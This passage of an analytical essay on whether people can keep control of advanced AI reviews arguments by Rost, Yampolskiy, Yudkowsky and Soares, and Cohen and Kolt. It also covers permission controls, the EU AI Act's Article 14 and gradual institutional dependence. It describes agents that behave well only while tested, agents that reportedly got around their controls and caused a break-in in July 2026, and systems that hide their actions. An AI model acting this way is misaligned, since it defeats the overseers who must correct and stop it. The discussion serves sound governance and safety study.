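This reply is right about surgeons and pilots, but medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could do so because they had seen it help a great many people.

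An AI planner's record is harder to rely on than that of aspirin, a doctor or a pilot. Aspirin is the same substance each time, and measuring the result does not change how it works. A planner can choose a plan it has never used before, and if its training rewarded good measurements, it may find a way to improve a patient's measurements without helping the patient. People also mostly understand the aims of doctors and pilots, and pilots share their passengers' risk of dying in a crash.

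Central banks are a closer comparison, because few citizens could assess the decisions they make for whole countries. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that these banks publish minutes and answer questions from legislators, and that their leaders can be replaced. These checks are partly independent, so if a bank's minutes are vague, legislators can still question its governor and see whether it met its inflation target.

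Rost argues that such checks would fail together if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system's performance. Suppose that each of three checks misses one bad decision in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same bad decision only once in 1,000. If all three rely on the same team of economists, a bad decision that the team fails to recognize gets past every check, so as many as one bad decision in ten could go undetected.

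The argument is weaker for checks that need little judgment. Legislators don't need to understand a central bank's models to dismiss a central banker who misses the target. Rost expects a sufficiently capable system to anticipate and shape the figures that people use to judge it. That would undermine a simple target, but a rule that blocks the system from making payments would still work as long as the system could not get around it.

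### Authority without reasons that people can assess

A system could produce good results and still have no right to make decisions for people. Rost separates these two issues by imagining a superintelligent system that tries to do what the law requires. A constitution limits it to one task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can suspend it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it.

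Rost is concerned that theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. The philosopher John Rawls held that citizens must be able to assess the reasons for political decisions. Philip Pettit held that people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. In Pettit's view, people would be unfree under a ruler whom nobody could challenge, even a kind and competent one. The philosopher David Estlund adds that knowing more than other people does not give someone authority over them.

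The system has a better chance of being legitimate under Joseph Raz's theory, which holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Citizens would then need to know only whether the system's directions had worked, not why. Rost considers this the most promising route, but points out that citizens would still have to estimate what would have happened without the system, which is hard if it has changed how the economy or the government works.

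The extent of the problem depends on why people cannot follow a system's reasons. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider estimates from COMPAS, a program that assesses how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but required warnings about the program's limits. The developer kept the program's workings hidden as a trade secret, although the underlying statistical model was simple. Rost calls this opacity, which better tools or disclosure could remove, and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people could not follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it.

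Rost concludes that the imagined system fails at least four of six conditions for acceptable government, including legitimacy and freedom from domination. Critics could object that conditions taken from democratic theory were bound to rule out a system that no citizen can understand. Rost replies that applying the same conditions to existing institutions produces mixed results, so they are not biased towards failure. This only partly answers the objection, since those institutions all consist of people. Rost also accepts that the conclusion about legitimacy would change if the system's reasoning were opaque rather than incomprehensible. Grandmasters have partly succeeded in learning AlphaZero's ideas, which gives some hope of this, but only within chess.

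### Arguments that people cannot control advanced AI

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control weaker systems. But being unable to control the worst case does not mean being unable to control weaker systems, and he accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable. The paper therefore cannot show that people will be unable to control a particular system whose capabilities fall between those two.

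Yampolskiy also objects that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. The lack of a proof is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the problem is unsolvable. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who declares safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

His best argument is that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety is not enough when a failure could end humanity. A constant 1% risk each year would add up to a 63% risk over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total over all future years would stay below 2%. His conclusion therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk, and a proof that the risk never reaches zero does not settle that question.

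Even perfect obedience would not solve the problem. Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that always obeyed at once might stop in the fast lane of a motorway. If it waited for a safer place, it would be putting its own judgment ahead of the literal order. Most passengers would want that, but the more often a system replaces people's literal instructions with its interpretation of what they mean, the more they depend on that interpretation being right.

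Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They point out that developers train a model rather than writing its goals into it, so they cannot choose precisely what it will end up pursuing. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals that leave no room for people, and to succeed by means people could not foresee. Developers could not learn from the first failure because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to halt such work worldwide.

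The argument can hold even if Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say how the superintelligence would win. Ravi expected to lose to Deep Blue without knowing its moves, because he knew its goal and its skill. Yudkowsky and Soares need similar confidence about a future system's goals and about its advantage outside games. There, missing facts, slow experiments and rivals can limit even a much better planner. They also need to show that lessons from weaker systems would not carry over. People survived the failures in July and could study them, but those agents could not have defeated humanity, so studying them might not prepare anyone for a system that could.

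*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues (Science, 2024), argues that it is hard to test safely whether some AI agents would escape human control. If an agent plans over a long period to obtain as much reward as possible, and is capable enough, it has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous. The paper therefore proposes prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

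This argument would still apply if people understood every plan the agent described, because the danger lies in a plan it does not reveal. It would also make thousands of clean test runs much less reassuring. The argument requires an agent that can distinguish tests from real use and has a goal that extends far beyond the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI by a large group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to make this distinction. Today's agents may not have such a goal, however, and developers could avoid creating one by rewarding each step separately, as MONA does, or look for one in a model's internal states instead of its behaviour.

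### Permissions, inspections and institutions

Other researchers think people can control AI systems mainly by limiting what the systems can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology, favour familiar measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. These measures do not require anyone to understand a system's plan, just as a gate can block requests to cancel other people's bookings without anyone knowing why the system made them.

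Industries have long used such methods to manage dangerous machinery. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, points to incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. But she says these practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can find ways around its controls, as OpenAI's agents did.

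The July incidents support part of each view. Better use of ordinary measures might have prevented much of the trouble. But OpenAI and AISI were two of the organisations best placed to know the risks, so the incidents also show that safeguards may be missing when people need them.

Strict limits also make agents less useful. An agent that cannot spend money, for example, cannot pay for Anna's class. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that effective oversight can be expensive and can remove an agent's main advantage, which is working without constant supervision. People may gradually loosen the limits because the agent has behaved well so far.

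### Official definitions and the July incidents

Whether people have already lost control of an AI system depends partly on how loss of control is defined. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a stricter definition from the same report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

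The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body established by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control more broadly. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the term means a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition does not mention whether people can regain control afterwards.

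| Definition of loss of control | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | The vending machine |
|---|---|---|
| No clear path to regaining control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | No, because people stopped them | No |
| People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | Arguably, because the controls failed for days | Only "direct" is in doubt |
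| People cannot reliably achieve the goals they set (Chin and colleagues) | Yes, if the goal was to keep the agents isolated | Yes, if the goal was to make a profit |

Much of the disagreement about the second row comes from the word "reliably". People were able to stop OpenAI's agents, but only after several days, when another company had already suffered a break-in. They may reasonably doubt that they could stop such a system next time.

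The UN panel neither calls the incident a severe loss of control nor predicts one. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says that researchers had identified three conditions that could lead to loss of control, and that all three came together that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It concludes that stopping one incident does not show that people can reliably control more capable agents.

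Critics of such language think it can hide the people involved. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticised the panel's preliminary report for defining AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. He worries that policies based on that definition will make it harder to hold those people accountable. Mitchell objects to talk of AI going rogue for a similar reason.

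Tracing is useful here because it allows us both to blame the developers and to study the agents' goals. Identifiable people chose the tests and safeguards, so part of the responsibility traces back to them. But tracing also requires that somebody could have understood what the agents might do. If no one could have anticipated that hundreds of agents would cooperate, naming a responsible manager afterwards would not mean that the company had meaningful control at the time.

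People can also choose to give control away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that loss of control could follow from a deliberate decision to release a highly autonomous system. This could happen even if everyone understood the system's plans.

### What Article 14 asks a person to understand

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of certain regulated products. Anna's booking agent would almost certainly fall outside these categories.

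Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
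- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties come close to the first half of tracing, which also requires somebody to know what the system can do. Article 14 does not require the overseer to understand why a particular plan would work. A manager who knew what the hospital's scheduling program could do, knew which shifts it had assigned and could reject its rota might satisfy the article without knowing why the rota was good. The duty to interpret the output correctly could require more, but the article does not specify how much.

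Gardhouse and colleagues think that Article 14 assumes too much about agents. The overseer may be unable to follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and a stop button cannot bring an agent to a "safe state" if its last action was irreversible. The article also places its main duties on the system's provider. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not clearly require it to carry out the provider's more complicated oversight measures.

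These rules do not apply yet because the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which many agents run. A voluntary code of practice for those models lists loss of control as a systemic risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues found that it contains little about how to control agents and does not discuss emergency stops.

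### Gradual dependence

Institutions can lose control even if no AI system escapes, by coming to depend on advice they can no longer evaluate. Suppose a town council has 20 planning officers and starts using an AI system to help decide where to build flood defences. The system's advice is better than theirs, so the council stops replacing officers who leave. If one in ten leaves each year, about seven remain after ten years. The council can still legally reject the system's advice, but it has fewer people who could judge when it should.

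The plans in this example need not be too difficult for people to understand. The officers could have learned to assess them, but the council saved money by not keeping the officers. The fifth step of the argument can therefore be true without the third. Dependence can also make the third step true later, because people who stop practising a skill may become unable to follow work that their predecessors would have understood.

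Rost describes three ways a system's authority could grow. Legislators might give it more tasks because it did the earlier ones well. In a crisis, they might let it exceed its powers and approve this afterwards because it worked. Because problems overlap, it could also be hard to say where its task ends. Flood defences affect housing, for example, and housing affects transport. Voters could support every extension and still end up with a government whose decisions they could not effectively challenge.

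The same could happen to whole societies. Jan Kulveit and others argue in a 2025 paper, summarised by Chin and colleagues, that incentives could lead the economy, culture and the state to drift away from what people want. Managers might prefer to keep people in charge, but a company that relied on slower human judgment might lose customers. This resembles Vinge's worry about competition, but it does not require any machine to seek power.

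People can rely on a system without permanently losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only if none of these offers a realistic way to regain control. The council could test this by running its planning office without the system for a month, or by having its own officers and a different supplier's system assess the same proposal.

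According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, the UN panel's preliminary report found that many countries cannot assess or shape advanced AI systems and so rely on technology they cannot fully understand or control. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* adds that these countries cannot build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. For now, much of this dependence is on foreign companies, whose staff know more about the systems. A government that depends on these companies has lost some control to other people, and it could regain some by training its own experts or negotiating better access.

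That remedy would not work if the companies' own staff could no longer evaluate the advice. The same is true of the council, so it has to maintain its expertise before it needs it. It could pay a few officers to keep making their own assessments and comparing them with the system's, but their salaries would become harder to justify with each year that the system was right.
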